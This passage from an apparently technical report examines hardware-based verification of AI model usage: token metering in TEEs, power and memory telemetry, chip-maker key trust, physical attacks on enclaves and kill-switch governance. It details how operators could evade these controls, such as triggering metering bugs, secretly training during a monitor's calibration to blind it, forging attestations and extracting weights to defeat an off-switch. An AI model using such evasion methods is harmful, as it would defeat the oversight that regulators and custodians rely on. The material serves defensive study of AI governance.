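| The machine processed 40 million tokens | A counter in the generation loop | The counting code has no bug that the operator can exploit |
| Model M processed them | A hash of the weights | The hash covers everything that shapes the model's behaviour |
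| The program applied the agreed rules | Rules inside the measured program | The rules work, and nothing can get around them |
| Nothing else ran | Nothing in the record | Outside evidence about the rest of the hardware |
| The use was harmless | Nothing in the token count | Content checks that recognise harmful use |

### Approved code can still miscount

Attestation shows which code runs, not that the code is free of bugs. Suppose the metering program counts tokens correctly except when a connection drops at one particular moment, when it counts none. The reviewers missed the bug and approved the program, so its hash matches the approved one and the chip signs its records. An operator who knows how to trigger the bug can use 60 million tokens and report 40 million. Every machine running the program has the same bug, so comparing machines won't reveal it. Test requests of known length would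 catch simple errors, but not one that the operator triggers on purpose.

The measurement also covers only the moment of launch. Gloria Z points out that a program can be present without running, and that a compromised kernel could alter files or swap software libraries after startup. Tinfoil, a company that offers private AI inference, narrows this gap with a small boot program that runs before the rest. It enforces a fixed configuration file, collects attestations from the GPUs and adds the results to the signed report. The custodian still has to trust that nobody breaks into the kernel after launch.

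### The hash has to identify the whole model

To show that model M produced the tokens, the program hashes the weights and includes the hash in the record. Gloria Z warns that a careless hashing scheme could give two different models the same hash, without anyone breaking the hash function. This could happen if a developer hashes the numbers but not their arrangement, perhaps to keep the architecture secret. The same six numbers can form a matrix with two rows or with three, and the two matrices give different results. It could also happen if the program hashes the weights before the server rounds them to fewer digits, as many servers do to save memory, because the hash doesn't show how coarse the rounding was.

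Standing instructions placed before every prompt can change a model's answers considerably, and so can a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning. The record therefore needs hashes of both, as well as of the main weights. The risk of missing such a change is small for a custodian that prepared all the files itself, but greater for an auditor, because a custodian might want a modified model to pass for the one a regulator approved.

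### Rules that ran and rules that worked

A record can also state that the program applied certain rules, such as a safety filter. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, built a system that proves this for individual answers. It works as follows:

1. The developer puts a public filter into a wrapper program and starts it in a TEE, which measures it.
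2. The wrapper loads the developer's private AI agent, which the hardware does not measure.
3. A user sends a prompt *x*. The wrapper runs the agent behind the filter and produces a response *r*.
4. The hardware signs the wrapper's measurement together with H(*x*, *r*).
5. The user compares the measurement with the published code, and the hash with the prompt and response.

Jin and colleagues tried changing a line of the filter, a byte of the attestation, or the response. Verification caught all 210 attempts. Running in the TEE made responses 25 to 38 percent slower, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second.

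The same method could show that a leased model's program enforced a speed limit or excluded a suspended customer. But Jin and colleagues warn against advertising it as proof of safety. The filter makes mistakes, and a malicious developer can study the public code to find ways past it. The unmeasured agent might also exploit a flaw in the wrapper, so they suggest accepting only agents made of text prompts, with no executable code. In their tests the filter's language model ran on an outside service, so the attestation proved only that the wrapper had called that service.

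### What else ran on Tuesday

The record would look the same if the operator had spent Tuesday training a forbidden model on other hardware in the same building. Activity on a second virtual machine or an unregistered GPU does not appear in the first machine's records. The operator can even use the same GPUs for another model by shutting down the leased program at midnight and restarting it at six. The records would then have a gap, with no information about what the GPUs were used for during those hours.

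The custodian can tolerate most of this, because its register of running copies lets it add up all the authorised use of model M. Only the use of a stolen copy of the weights would be missing from the total. But an auditor who enforces a limit on all AI computing at a site needs reports that cover all of it, because even a small gap would defeat the limit's purpose.

Gloria Z's example of 10,000 GPUs, mentioned earlier, shows how small. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second each, the unreported 1 percent reaches the proposed treaty's strict threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> operations after

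10<sup>24</sup> / (0.01 × 10<sup>4</sup> × 10<sup>15</sup>) = 10<sup>7</sup> seconds ≈ 116 days.

This assumes the hidden GPUs run at their full rated speed. At 40 percent of that speed, they would need about 290 days, which is still less than a year.

To be sure that the operator can't reach the threshold within a year at full speed, an auditor must account for all but about 0.3 percent of the site's capacity. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, the margin shrinks to 0.03 percent. Records that cover 99 percent of the GPUs would therefore leave room for a violation at either site.

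### Evidence from outside the record

#### Attesting every chip

Gloria Z suggests that usage reports might be complete for a data centre if every chip in it had to attest to running approved code. The chips would have to attest often enough that none could do much unreported work between attestations.

This limits what the listed chips can do, but it depends on the list being complete. O'Gara and colleagues note that operators can report selectively unless the verifier knows how a cluster is wired and which devices belong to it. Operators can also split a job across several data centres or computing providers, so that someone who sees only one of them can't tell how large the job is.

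#### Adding up the declared work

An auditor can also compare the declared work with the most computing the site could have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) calls this compute accounting. If verified work used nearly all of that capacity, too little remains for a violation. This accounting is rarely exact. For example, chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run declared as 10<sup>25</sup> operations may have taken 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

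Counting operations works even worse for inference. The 100-GPU site in the earlier example used about 2 percent of its arithmetic capacity, so even an honest operator's count would leave 98 percent unaccounted for. Hours of chip use are a better unit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests measuring these hours with an electricity meter on each server's power supply, protected by tamper-evident packaging and video cameras.

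The operator can still hide chip-hours by working more efficiently than the auditor assumes. If the auditor expects a declared job to take 1,000 chip-hours and the operator's software finishes it in 500, the operator can use the other 500 for undeclared work. The auditor therefore has to time some of the declared jobs on the same hardware, using the fastest software available.

#### Measuring electric current

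Site-wide power measurements are, in principle, precise enough to detect a hidden 1 percent of a site's compute. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kilowatt in practice (Parshall, 2026, *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*). A site with 10,000 of them therefore draws about 10 megawatts, and a hidden 1 percent would draw 100 kilowatts. Even a meter with an error of 0.5 percent is accurate to within 50 kilowatts. It is harder to know how much power the declared work should have drawn, because demand for inference rises and falls all day.

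A sensor on each GPU gives more detail. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 GPU and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, inference, training and attempts to disguise training. Kimpson fitted a statistical model only to the declared activities, which were idling, reading prompts and generating text. The monitor scored the current in overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the declared work.

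It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few to estimate a rate, but if 10,000 GPUs each produced one every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive more than 1,100 an hour.

The weak point is the recording of declared work that the monitor learns from. Kimpson tested what happens when it is faulty:

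- If the recording leaves out a declared activity altogether, the monitor usually sounds the alarm whenever that activity occurs. With idling left out, it was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time, so the verifier would notice the mistake.
- If the operator secretly trains during the recording, the monitor can go blind without any sign of trouble. It sets its alarm threshold so that 5 percent of a reference recording lies above it. Adding 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones, or about 90 seconds to 28 minutes, raised the threshold so far that the monitor missed the best-hidden training run entirely.

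Verifiers therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with their own training runs. These runs should be well hidden, because the blinded monitor still detected undisguised training more than 99 percent of the time.

The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters, and the operator did not adapt to the detector. It did not test a form of disguised fine-tuning that reduced detection to 43 percent in one earlier study of a different method. An alarm means only that the GPU's activity did not match what was declared, and the cause could be training, scientific computing or a mistake in the paperwork. Because all the inference came from one small model, the results don't show whether the probe could tell model M from another language model.

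Network traffic is another check, because GPUs that train together exchange data in a different pattern from GPUs that serve users. An operator would then have to fake both the power and the traffic, and keep the two consistent with each other.

#### Testing what is in a GPU's memory

A verifier can also send a GPU a task that the GPU can finish on time only if certain data is already in its memory. Suppose model M's weights take up 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory. The verifier sends a nonce and asks for a hash of the nonce and all the weights. The chip reads about 3 trillion bytes a second from its own memory, so reading the weights takes about 20 milliseconds. If the operator has moved the weights out to make room for another model, they must be reloaded over the link to the server, which carries about 64 billion bytes a second in each direction. Reloading them takes nearly a second, so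 the answer arrives late.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji et al., 2026) studies such a memory test and three kinds of timed puzzle. In one puzzle, the GPU multiplies large random matrices, which takes longer if it is busy with other work. The tests need no TEE or trusted firmware, so they could still provide some evidence if an operator had broken both. The paper describes the results as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

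A memory test limits what else a known GPU can hold at the moment of the test. The operator can swap models between tests, so the tests have to be frequent and randomly timed, and each one takes capacity away from paying users. A second, smaller model could also fit in any memory the test doesn't cover.

#### Recomputing a random sample

An operator could hide training by filling its records with inference that never took place, so that the declared hours add up. Recomputation catches this. In the version that Gloria Z describes, all encrypted traffic passes through a gateway, and the auditor picks packets at random. The operator must show that each selected packet belongs to a declaration it has already committed to, then repeat the computation in a protected virtual machine that keeps the data and the model private.

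If a share *q* of the declarations is false and the auditor checks *k* of them, the chance of missing every false one is

(1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If 1 percent of the records are false, 300 random checks have about a 5 percent chance of missing all of them. The records need to include the random choices made during generation, or rerunning the model will produce different text.

Because the auditor samples the traffic rather than the operator's list, the method can also reveal undeclared requests. Work that sends almost nothing through the gateway, such as training on data already inside the building, is unlikely to appear in the sample. Kimpson notes that power measurements place much tighter limits on hidden computing once the verifier can re-run the declared work and see how much power it draws.

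#### Searching for undeclared sites

None of these methods covers a building that the auditor doesn't know about. Parshall examines how well electricity data can be used to find one. The study's smallest case is a cluster equivalent to 16 H100s, the largest that the proposed treaty would leave unregistered. Running at full speed, such a cluster would take about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but an operator could train one model across hundreds of these sites.

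With cooling, a cluster of this size draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households and too much for an ordinary home. It would stand out on its own business meter because it runs around the clock, while a typical business uses only about half its peak load on average. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load that steady. Utilities have found hidden loads of this size before. In British Columbia, thousands of cannabis growers were stealing an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts each, and the utility cut the theft by more than 80 percent after comparing measurements at different points in the grid.

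A cluster hidden behind the meter of a factory that uses at least five times as much power would not show up in this way, so finding one takes physical inspection. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the number of visits would be similar to the roughly 30,000 the US workplace safety agency makes each year. The estimate doesn't cover sites that generate their own power off the grid.

### What the tokens were for

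Forty million tokens might be a ministry's routine correspondence or preparation for a cyberattack. A harmful answer of 1,000 tokens would make up 0.0025 percent of that total. The record also breaks the total down by type of token, but large numbers of reasoning and cached tokens suggest only that an agent is at work, not what it is doing.

A classifier inside the TEE could add some information about purpose. It would read each prompt and answer in protected memory and add a line to the record, such as "37 requests flagged". Gloria Z suggests sending flagged conversations to a second private system that decides how to handle them under its own privacy rules. The custodian and the auditor would then see the number of flags without reading anyone's text.

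That number would be rough. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an open safety filter, on a public collection of toxic and harmless chats. It found 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 59 percent of what it flagged was unsafe. For every 1,000 unsafe texts, it would miss 460 and wrongly flag about 375 safe ones. In ordinary office use, where unsafe requests are much rarer, most flags would be wrong. Stronger filters exist, but any filter that judges requests one at a time will struggle with a user who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces.

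### What usage data reveals about customers

Even a usage record that contains no text reveals something about the people who use the model. Hourly totals show when an organisation works and how quickly it is adopting AI. If a defence ministry's use triples at three on a Sunday morning, a custodian in another country can tell that something is happening. A company might not want its model supplier, which may also be a competitor, to know how much its research department relies on the model.

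Records of single requests reveal much more. If a record shows a request with 48,212 input tokens at 10:42, anyone who has a leaked document of exactly that length has good reason to suspect that somebody in the organisation submitted it to the model.

Hourly or daily totals reduce this risk, but requests to renew permission can undo the benefit. In the block scheme described earlier, a busy site requests a new block of a million tokens about every minute and a half. The custodian can therefore follow demand almost minute by minute, even if usage records arrive only hourly. The program could avoid this by contacting the custodian on a fixed schedule and requesting the same amount each time, whether or not it has used up the last block. The custodian would then have to accept more unused permission outstanding at quiet times.

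The law is also unsettled. Ansari considers monitoring individual queries closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and finds it unclear whether privacy laws such as the European Union's GDPR allow it in the detail that enforcement would need. The user, the provider, the chip maker and the data centre may also be in four different countries. A custodian that needs only a total for billing therefore has a good reason not to collect more detailed data.

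### Zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a given model produced a given output from a given input, without revealing the model's weights. The person checking the proof relies on mathematics and doesn't have to trust a chip. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that each proof certifies one precisely specified computation, and that checking a proof takes little computation but producing one takes a lot.

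Proving an inference is getting faster. In March 2026, *NanoZK* (2026) projected a proving time of about two minutes for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, based on measurements of still smaller networks. In November, *Sable* (2026) reported an actual proof for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. It took 92 seconds on one GPU for a prompt of about 4,000 tokens. By the 2*N* rule, processing that prompt takes about 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations, or about a second on a modern GPU running at a fraction of its rated speed. The proof therefore takes roughly a hundred times as long as the inference. Tuesday's 40 million tokens would make 10,000 such prompts, and proving them all would occupy the GPU for more than ten days. *Sable* also doesn't yet have the zero-knowledge mode that would keep the weights secret from the person checking the proof.

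A proof that took less compute would still not suit a leased model by itself. The operator would need the weights to produce the proof, and the custodian wants to hide the weights from the operator. Proofs also do not show that a report covers all usage. An operator can prove 40 million tokens of honest inference and run another 40 million without producing any proofs.

### How Ansari rates these methods against a hostile operator

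Ansari's September 2026 study gives an overall assessment of how such controls hold up when the party that runs the model is hostile. It rates 20 mechanisms against 12 kinds of adversary. These combine three levels of capability with four roles: the model's developer, its deployer, its user, and someone who retrains it. Each rating is adequate, partial, inadequate or not applicable, and Ansari chose the more cautious one when in doubt. The operator of a leased model is a deployer, so these are the ratings that matter here:

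| Mechanism | Low-capability deployer | Medium-capability deployer | State-level deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token accounting for each request | Inadequate | Partial | Inadequate |
| TEE attestation of inference | Partial | Adequate | Partial |
| Off-switch | Adequate | Partial | Inadequate |

Of the 20 mechanisms, 17 are inadequate against a state-level deployer, mostly because a state can run models on its own infrastructure, where a commercial provider's meters and filters don't apply. The other three (TEE attestation, cryptographic signing of an agent's tool calls, and rate limits) are partially adequate.

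Ansari assigned the ratings alone, using published research and the documentation of four commercial providers. An engineer who had not seen those ratings then rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two. That gives a weighted kappa of 0.74, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The weighting counts near misses as partial agreement, and without it kappa is 0.53. Ansari adds that changing a single rating would shift the weighted figure by about 0.13.

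This check provides little evidence about the ratings in the table above. The second rater judged how ready each mechanism is for use, not how well it resists an adversary, and TEE attestation was the only one of the table's three mechanisms in the sample. Some of the adversary ratings are also hard to reconcile. Token accounting and TEE attestation are both rated higher against a medium-capability deployer than against a weaker one, although the stronger deployer can do anything the weaker one can.

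The rows for token accounting and the off-switch also describe features of commercial services, so the attestation row is the better guide to a meter and a lease that run inside a TEE. Ansari rates attestation as only partial against a state because a state might compromise the chip maker's keys or the attestation service.

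## Dependence on physical security and on the chip maker

The key release, the usage records and the lease all depend on the chip withstanding attacks by whoever possesses it, and on the manufacturer certifying only genuine chips. Chip makers did not design commercial TEEs to resist an owner who attacks the hardware.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes a TEE as separating three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, a processor maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. The expected adversary is a dishonest administrator or an intruder who works through software. The cloud company could also physically open its servers, but it would risk losing many customers and has its own reasons to guard against rogue employees, so chip makers leave physical security to it.

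The operator of a leased model runs the chip, owns the building, employs the guards and may profit from a break-in. The operator's cameras and locked cages keep strangers out, but they do not protect the custodian from the operator. Gloria Z sees the same mismatch in treaties, where the adversary is a state that wants to train models in secret, not a provider cutting corners. AI companies gain little from hardening their products against such a state, so commercial demand alone is unlikely to produce the protection that treaties need.

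### What the chip makers exclude

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, written for proprietary models on customers' own servers, lists what the design does not protect against. Most of these exclusions matter more in a lease than in a cloud.

| NVIDIA excludes | Consequence for a leased model |
|---|---|
| Physical attack | The operator has the machine and as much time as it wants |
| Side channels | Timing, power use or memory access patterns can reveal secrets |
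| Vulnerable inference code | A bug can let an attacker into the TEE |
| A malicious image from the model provider | The hardware shields the custodian's program from the operator even if it steals the operator's data |
| Logging of prompts by the application | Users' text can leave the TEE through the approved program |
| A compromised attestation or key-release administrator | The key can go to an unapproved program |
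| Loss of availability | The operator can stop the model, but not keep it running |

On the last point NVIDIA is blunt: "Confidential computing isn't a defense against denial of service." An off-switch can tolerate that.

Intel (2026) distinguishes software attacks from physical attacks and describes two modes of its memory protection. Logical integrity marks whether each line of memory belongs to a TEE. Cryptographic integrity adds a short authentication code to each line, which reveals many kinds of tampering.

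| Protection | Software attack, either mode | Physical attack, logical mode | Physical attack, cryptographic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Against replay of old contents | Yes | No | No |

Confidentiality is only partial because the encryption holds against "adversaries that can only see ciphertext once", such as someone who gets at the memory during a restart, while an operator can watch its own machine for months. The last row means that the meter's counter, if kept in memory, is safe from being set back only when the attacker is limited to software. The authentication codes used for cryptographic integrity take up space that the memory would otherwise use for error correction, which makes the server less reliable, so an honest operator may prefer to leave cryptographic integrity off. A custodian that wants it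 should write it into the contract.

AMD sets a similar limit on what it protects against. Singh's *SEV-SNP Overview* lists protection against "offline" physical attacks but not against advanced ones. AMD has also declined to fix several published weaknesses on these grounds. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no mitigations for an attack that requires access to the motherboard. AMD's *SNPeek* classes the side channels in a research toolkit as "already known, documented, and out of scope", but points to newer processor features in response.

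Buyers can easily find claims of stronger physical protection than any of the three chip makers promises. For example, RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats a claim by the digital-asset company Vaultody that hardware enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

### The results of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, researchers showed that physical access was enough to defeat the memory confidentiality of current Intel and AMD servers. According to their statement in SecurityWeek, physical access also broke GPU attestation. Intel kept such attacks out of scope in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

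The attack affected NVIDIA's GPUs because their protected mode relies on a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Even with a genuine GPU and intact NVIDIA keys, the combined evidence cannot be trusted if the processor's half is false.

Two other attacks from 2025 affected third-generation Xeon processors, the generation that AIGovTool ran on. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the attacks could expose SGX attestation keys, but did not plan to list these attacks in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It added that cryptographic integrity, available on its newer processors, gives extra protection against one of the two.

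Some attacks do not require opening the machine. Tom's Hardware reported a flaw in AMD's platform that let a malicious host forge attestation reports through software alone.

Chip makers have started to do more than their threat models require. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a flaw that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model, but AMD still released fixes. According to AMD's feature list, its EPYC 9006 processors, code-named Venice, add "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations", but the list doesn't name the attacks they cover. TechRadar's *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* gives the end of 2026 as the target for the largest model and 2027 for the full range. Servers that operators have already installed will not gain the new processors' protections.

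### What a break does to the weights, the meter and the switch

| What fails | Weights | Meter | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of memory | A copy can escape for good | The operator may obtain the signing key and write false records | Still stops protected copies, but not an escaped one |
| Integrity of memory | At risk if the altered program releases them | The operator can lower the count | The operator can extend a lease |
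| Attestation key | At risk at the next key release | False records pass until revocation | A false program can obtain leases and ignore their limits |
| Availability | Safe | Reports stop | The model stops |

The weights are the most exposed because a single success anywhere is enough. A model with 100 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 100 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Suppose a custodian leases it to 50 operators, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of extracting the weights in a given year. The chance that none of them does so is

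0.98<sup>50</sup> ≈ 36 percent.

A copy is then more likely than not to escape within the year, although each site looks fairly safe by itself.

An operator that falsifies its meter's records affects only its own total, and the custodian can correct the bill if it finds out later. The custodian's ledger still shows how many tokens it granted, but that figure is no longer an upper limit on use, because an altered program can keep running after its allowance runs out.

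An operator can defeat the switch by running the model in a program that never asks for a lease. To do that, it needs either the decrypted weights or a way to alter the protected program. Breaking the chip doesn't let the operator issue leases, because the custodian signs them with a private key that is not on the operator's machine.

If the key server accepts a forged attestation, it sends the decryption key to a program outside any TEE, and that loss is permanent. If an operator uses the forgery only to sign false records, the custodian can end the fraud by rejecting the signing key. A custodian that learns of a forgery flaw should therefore suspend key releases before sorting out the records.

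### Revocation and firmware recovery

When a flaw lies in firmware, the custodian can restore trust in the chip without replacing it by raising the minimum firmware version that its key server and lease server accept. AMD's May security bulletin lists the version to require for each affected processor (AMD, 2026). Operators get the corrected firmware from their server manufacturers. Programs still running on the old firmware stop when their leases end.

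If only one chip's key has leaked, the custodian can reject that chip's certificate and leave the others alone.

The custodian has to check the value that shows whether a chip has the fix. According to AMD's August 2026 advisory, the update for one processor family, the EPYC 7003, left the boot loader's version number unchanged, so a custodian that checked only that number could not tell whether the chip had the fix. The advisory lists a separate status bit to check. AMD likewise made the fix visible in the attestation report for an earlier flaw, which let an administrator load malicious microcode (the processor's lowest-level instructions).

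There is also a case for always requiring the newest firmware. AMD released the first fixes for the August flaw in November 2025, nine months before the advisory, so a custodian that required current firmware had that protection before it could have known about the flaw.

Gloria Z argues that verifiers should treat old versions as insecure as soon as a patch exists. With 24-hour leases, a custodian can enforce this within a day on any chip that still reports its version accurately. However, honest operators who are waiting for an update from their server manufacturer would also lose access to the model. A custodian might give a hospital an extra week to update, but anyone exploiting the flaw would have that week too.

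Neither company offered an update to address the physical attacks of October 2025. The custodian can revoke chips it knows an operator has compromised, but it will rarely know which chips those are. When it doesn't know, it can refuse a whole generation of processors, including those of every honest operator.

None of these measures can recover weights that have already been stolen. The custodian can change the encryption key, re-encrypt its files and blacklist the chip, but an operator with a decrypted copy can run the model without the key, the files or the chip. New firmware protects the next model, but the stolen one loses its value only as better models surpass it.

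### The chip maker's keys

NVIDIA controls both the key fused into an H100 and the firmware the GPU will run (Nertney, 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). Intel and AMD have similar control over their processors, so any of the three companies could in principle certify a fake device or sign firmware that makes a genuine device report falsely.

Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key can produce valid attestations for any measurement without possessing a chip. An ordinary program could then pass all the custodian's checks by posing as a protected machine running the approved meter, and the custodian would send it the decryption key. A stolen certifying key casts doubt on every chip whose certificate depends on it, whereas a physical attack compromises one machine at a time.

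The danger differs between the parties. An American custodian that leases a model to an allied government may have little fear of American chip makers. The ally relies on the same companies to assure it that the custodian's sealed program does only what the parties agreed, and it may worry that Washington could pressure those companies. Gloria Z considers it probably unacceptable for a treaty between rivals to rely only on chip makers from one country.

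Outsiders can check little of this. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* instruments only the GPU's kernel module, because it is the system's one open-source component, and relies on reasoned speculation for some of the rest.

#### Open designs

OpenTitan and Caliptra are public designs for a chip's root of trust, so anyone can inspect them for flaws or back doors. Some open designs are already in commercial products, including Chromebooks, and AMD lists an integrated Caliptra as a feature of the EPYC 9006.

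An open design doesn't prove that the factory built the circuit as published, and the rest of the processor remains closed. StorageReview reports that Venice will also carry Device Provenance, a manufacturing history that the chip can attest to. That history could help expose a substituted part, but the buyer still has to trust whoever recorded it.

#### Keys from several parties

A chip could carry keys certified by several organisations, and the custodian could accept a report only if every key had signed it. A forger would then have to compromise every key. If each of three organisations had an independent 1 percent chance of losing its key, the chance of losing all three would be one in a million. In practice the risks are linked, because one factory might install all the keys and, if dishonest, could copy them. Each organisation could also block certification by withholding its approval.

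Physically unclonable functions derive a chip's identity from tiny variations in its manufacture, so nobody has to generate a key and install it. Ansari cites work that calls for more research on the security and feasibility of these functions.

In a simpler approach available now, an inspector could record the chips' public keys on site, and the custodian could accept only those keys. The custodian would then reject a false device with a new certificate, even if the chip maker's own key had signed that certificate. Intel notes that a platform's owner can use its machines' certificates to prove which ones it controls. On AMD's chips, the inspector would have to record the keys again after each firmware update that changes them.

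#### Sampling chips

Inspectors can also take chips at random and cut them open in a laboratory. They are more likely to catch tampering when the operator has altered many chips. If the operator has altered one chip out of 1,000 and inspectors destroy 50, they have a 5 percent chance of finding it. Random inspection therefore protects the weights poorly, because the operator can extract them through a single altered chip.

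Sampling is much better at catching a back door built into the whole production run, because every sample contains it, although the laboratory must still be able to recognise it. Ansari considers this kind of supply-chain compromise the more serious threat from states. A state laboratory can edit or probe individual chips, but doing this to thousands of them would probably be too expensive.

### Tamper evidence or tamper-proof chips

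Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be tamper-proof, as long as any attack by its owner leaves evidence that inspectors will later find. This approach follows the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines accounts of nuclear material with visits, remote surveillance and environmental samples. For AI hardware, inspectors could put servers in sealed enclosures, film them, and compare the chips with a registry.

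Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, while high-security chip enclosures, such as the one proposed for flexHEG, could take years. Existing products are also a weak basis for a tamper-proof chip. Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

However, tamper evidence reveals an attack only after it has happened. If inspectors visit every 30 days, an operator can break a seal the day after a visit and have the weights for nearly a month before anyone notices. Inspection is also labour-intensive, and it works only while the operator lets inspectors in. A tamper-proof chip would erase its keys during the attack. O'Gara and colleagues consider such robust protection essential, potentially against state-level attackers, but list it as an open research problem.

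The better approach depends on what the custodian wants to protect. Tamper evidence is usually enough for the meter, because a custodian that finds a broken seal can discard the month's records, charge for the full allowance and refuse the next lease. It can also be enough for the switch if a month of unauthorised running is tolerable and no copy has left the machine. Evidence of tampering is little help once the weights have been stolen, so the custodian needs something that prevents the theft.

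Until such chips exist, the practical substitute is a guarded site. A third party or guards from both sides control the room, and the operator administers the machines only over the network. An adversary then has to work through software, which is the situation chip makers designed their TEEs for. However, the operator loses part of what it wanted from a lease, because it no longer has full control of the machines.

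### Three kinds of operator

An operator that weighs costs and benefits has a reason to attack if

*V* > *C* + *d* · *P*,

where *V* is what it gains, *C* is the cost of the attack, *d* is the chance of being caught and *P* is the penalty. Suppose a company could avoid $3 million in fees with an attack that costs $500,000. If it has a 20 percent chance of being caught and would then lose $50 million in damages and business, the attack has an expected cost of $10.5 million and makes no sense. A criminal group behind a front company can disappear before anyone collects the penalty, which leaves only the $500,000. For a state, *V* may be a military advantage worth far more than any of these sums.

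Ansari divides adversaries along similar lines. The table matches them to the protections described above.

| Operator | Likely attacks | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial customer | Altered firmware and settings, flaws in the licence check | An ordinary TEE, current firmware, a contract with penalties, occasional audits |
| Criminal group | The same, plus physical attacks on selected machines | Identity checks before the lease, a guarded site, no delivery of dangerous models |
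| State | Laboratory attacks on a few chips, back doors in the supply chain, pressure on chip makers | A jointly guarded site, sealed enclosures, chip sampling, keys from several countries |

Existing products suit the commercial customer reasonably well. The main physical risk is a rogue employee, and the customer has its own reasons to prevent that.

The criminal threat comes from a front company or a bribed technician at a legitimate customer, since no custodian would knowingly lease a model to a criminal group. Ansari thinks criminal groups could attack small security circuits with commercially available tools. Checking who the customer is and who can enter the server room may therefore do more good than adding another layer of encryption.

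Against a state, Ansari requires only that tampering be detectable. This can make usage reports credible, because a state that wants to keep the agreement has reason to avoid leaving evidence of tampering. But detection does not keep the weights secret. Gloria Z regards extracting keys through physical access as relatively easy in a treaty setting, and a state needs to succeed only once to have a permanent copy of the weights. A custodian that could not accept a state having such a copy should not put the weights on machines that state controls.

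## Who may hold the switch

The protections described so far guard the switch against the operator. They do not protect the operator if the custodian misuses the switch, and a hospital or ministry may depend on the model by the time that happens. Frazier (2026) warns in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers want AI kill switches without having settled who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified.

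In practice, whoever has the private key that signs the leases or, for a switch in the chip, the licences holds the switch. Petrie leaves the choice open and mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as candidates. The model's developer and the chip maker are the other obvious candidates.

| Holder | By mistake | Under pressure | After a theft of its keys |
|---|---|---|---|
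| Developer | A billing error or a broken lease server stops its customers' copies | Its government makes it cut off a foreign customer, or a big customer talks it out of a justified shutdown | The thief can renew leases on the developer's models |
| Chip maker | Faulty firmware stops every program on the affected chips, including other companies' models | Its government makes it disable chips abroad | The thief can license any chip, and with the firmware key can remove the check |
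| National regulator | A misjudged incident shuts down a model everywhere | Ministers use the switch as a bargaining chip | Smuggled chips keep working |
| Group of states | A missed deadline lets permissions expire | One member sells its vote | Little happens unless the thief has enough members' keys |

The developer is the natural holder of the switch for a leased model. It knows the model best, and its switch affects only its own products. But it is also a party to every dispute about fees, and it may compete with its customers. A chip maker's switch affects far more people, and the chip maker has no special knowledge of which models are dangerous. A regulator can weigh harm to the public, and courts can review its decisions. But its key would also work on chips in other countries, where it has no legal authority.

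A group of states is the hardest holder to capture and probably the slowest to act. Ansari reviews several such proposals, including a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "Global Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits on operations, offline licences and chip registries. Ansari finds that these schemes depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist in a form good enough for governance.

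If the holders of a lease can't agree, nobody renews it and the model stops, whereas deadlock in an ordinary committee usually leaves things as they are.

### Any three of five

Dividing the key among several holders reduces the risk from any one of them. Petrie suggests a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate to issue a licence. A threshold signature is a convenient way to do this. Each of *n* holders has a share of the private key, and any *k* of them can together produce one signature, which the program or chip checks against one public key.

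A toy example has five holders and a threshold of three. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so each result is the remainder after division by 17.

1. The private key is 5. A dealer hides it in the formula *f*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x* + *x*², which equals the key at *x* = 0. The dealer chose the other two coefficients at random.
2. Holder number *i* receives the share *f*(*i*). The five shares are 9, 15, 6, 16 and 11.
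3. The lease has a hash of 4. Holders 1, 2 and 3 agree to renew, so each multiplies 4 by its own share. They get 2, 9 and 7.
4. Anyone can combine these partial signatures: 3 × 2 − 3 × 9 + 7 = −14, which is 3 modulo 17.
5. The whole key would have given the same signature, because 5 × 4 = 20, which is also 3.

The multipliers 3, −3 and 1 are used to calculate a parabola's value at *x* = 0 from its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3. Another group of three holders would use different multipliers. Two holders can't sign, because a parabola through two known points can still have any value at *x* = 0.

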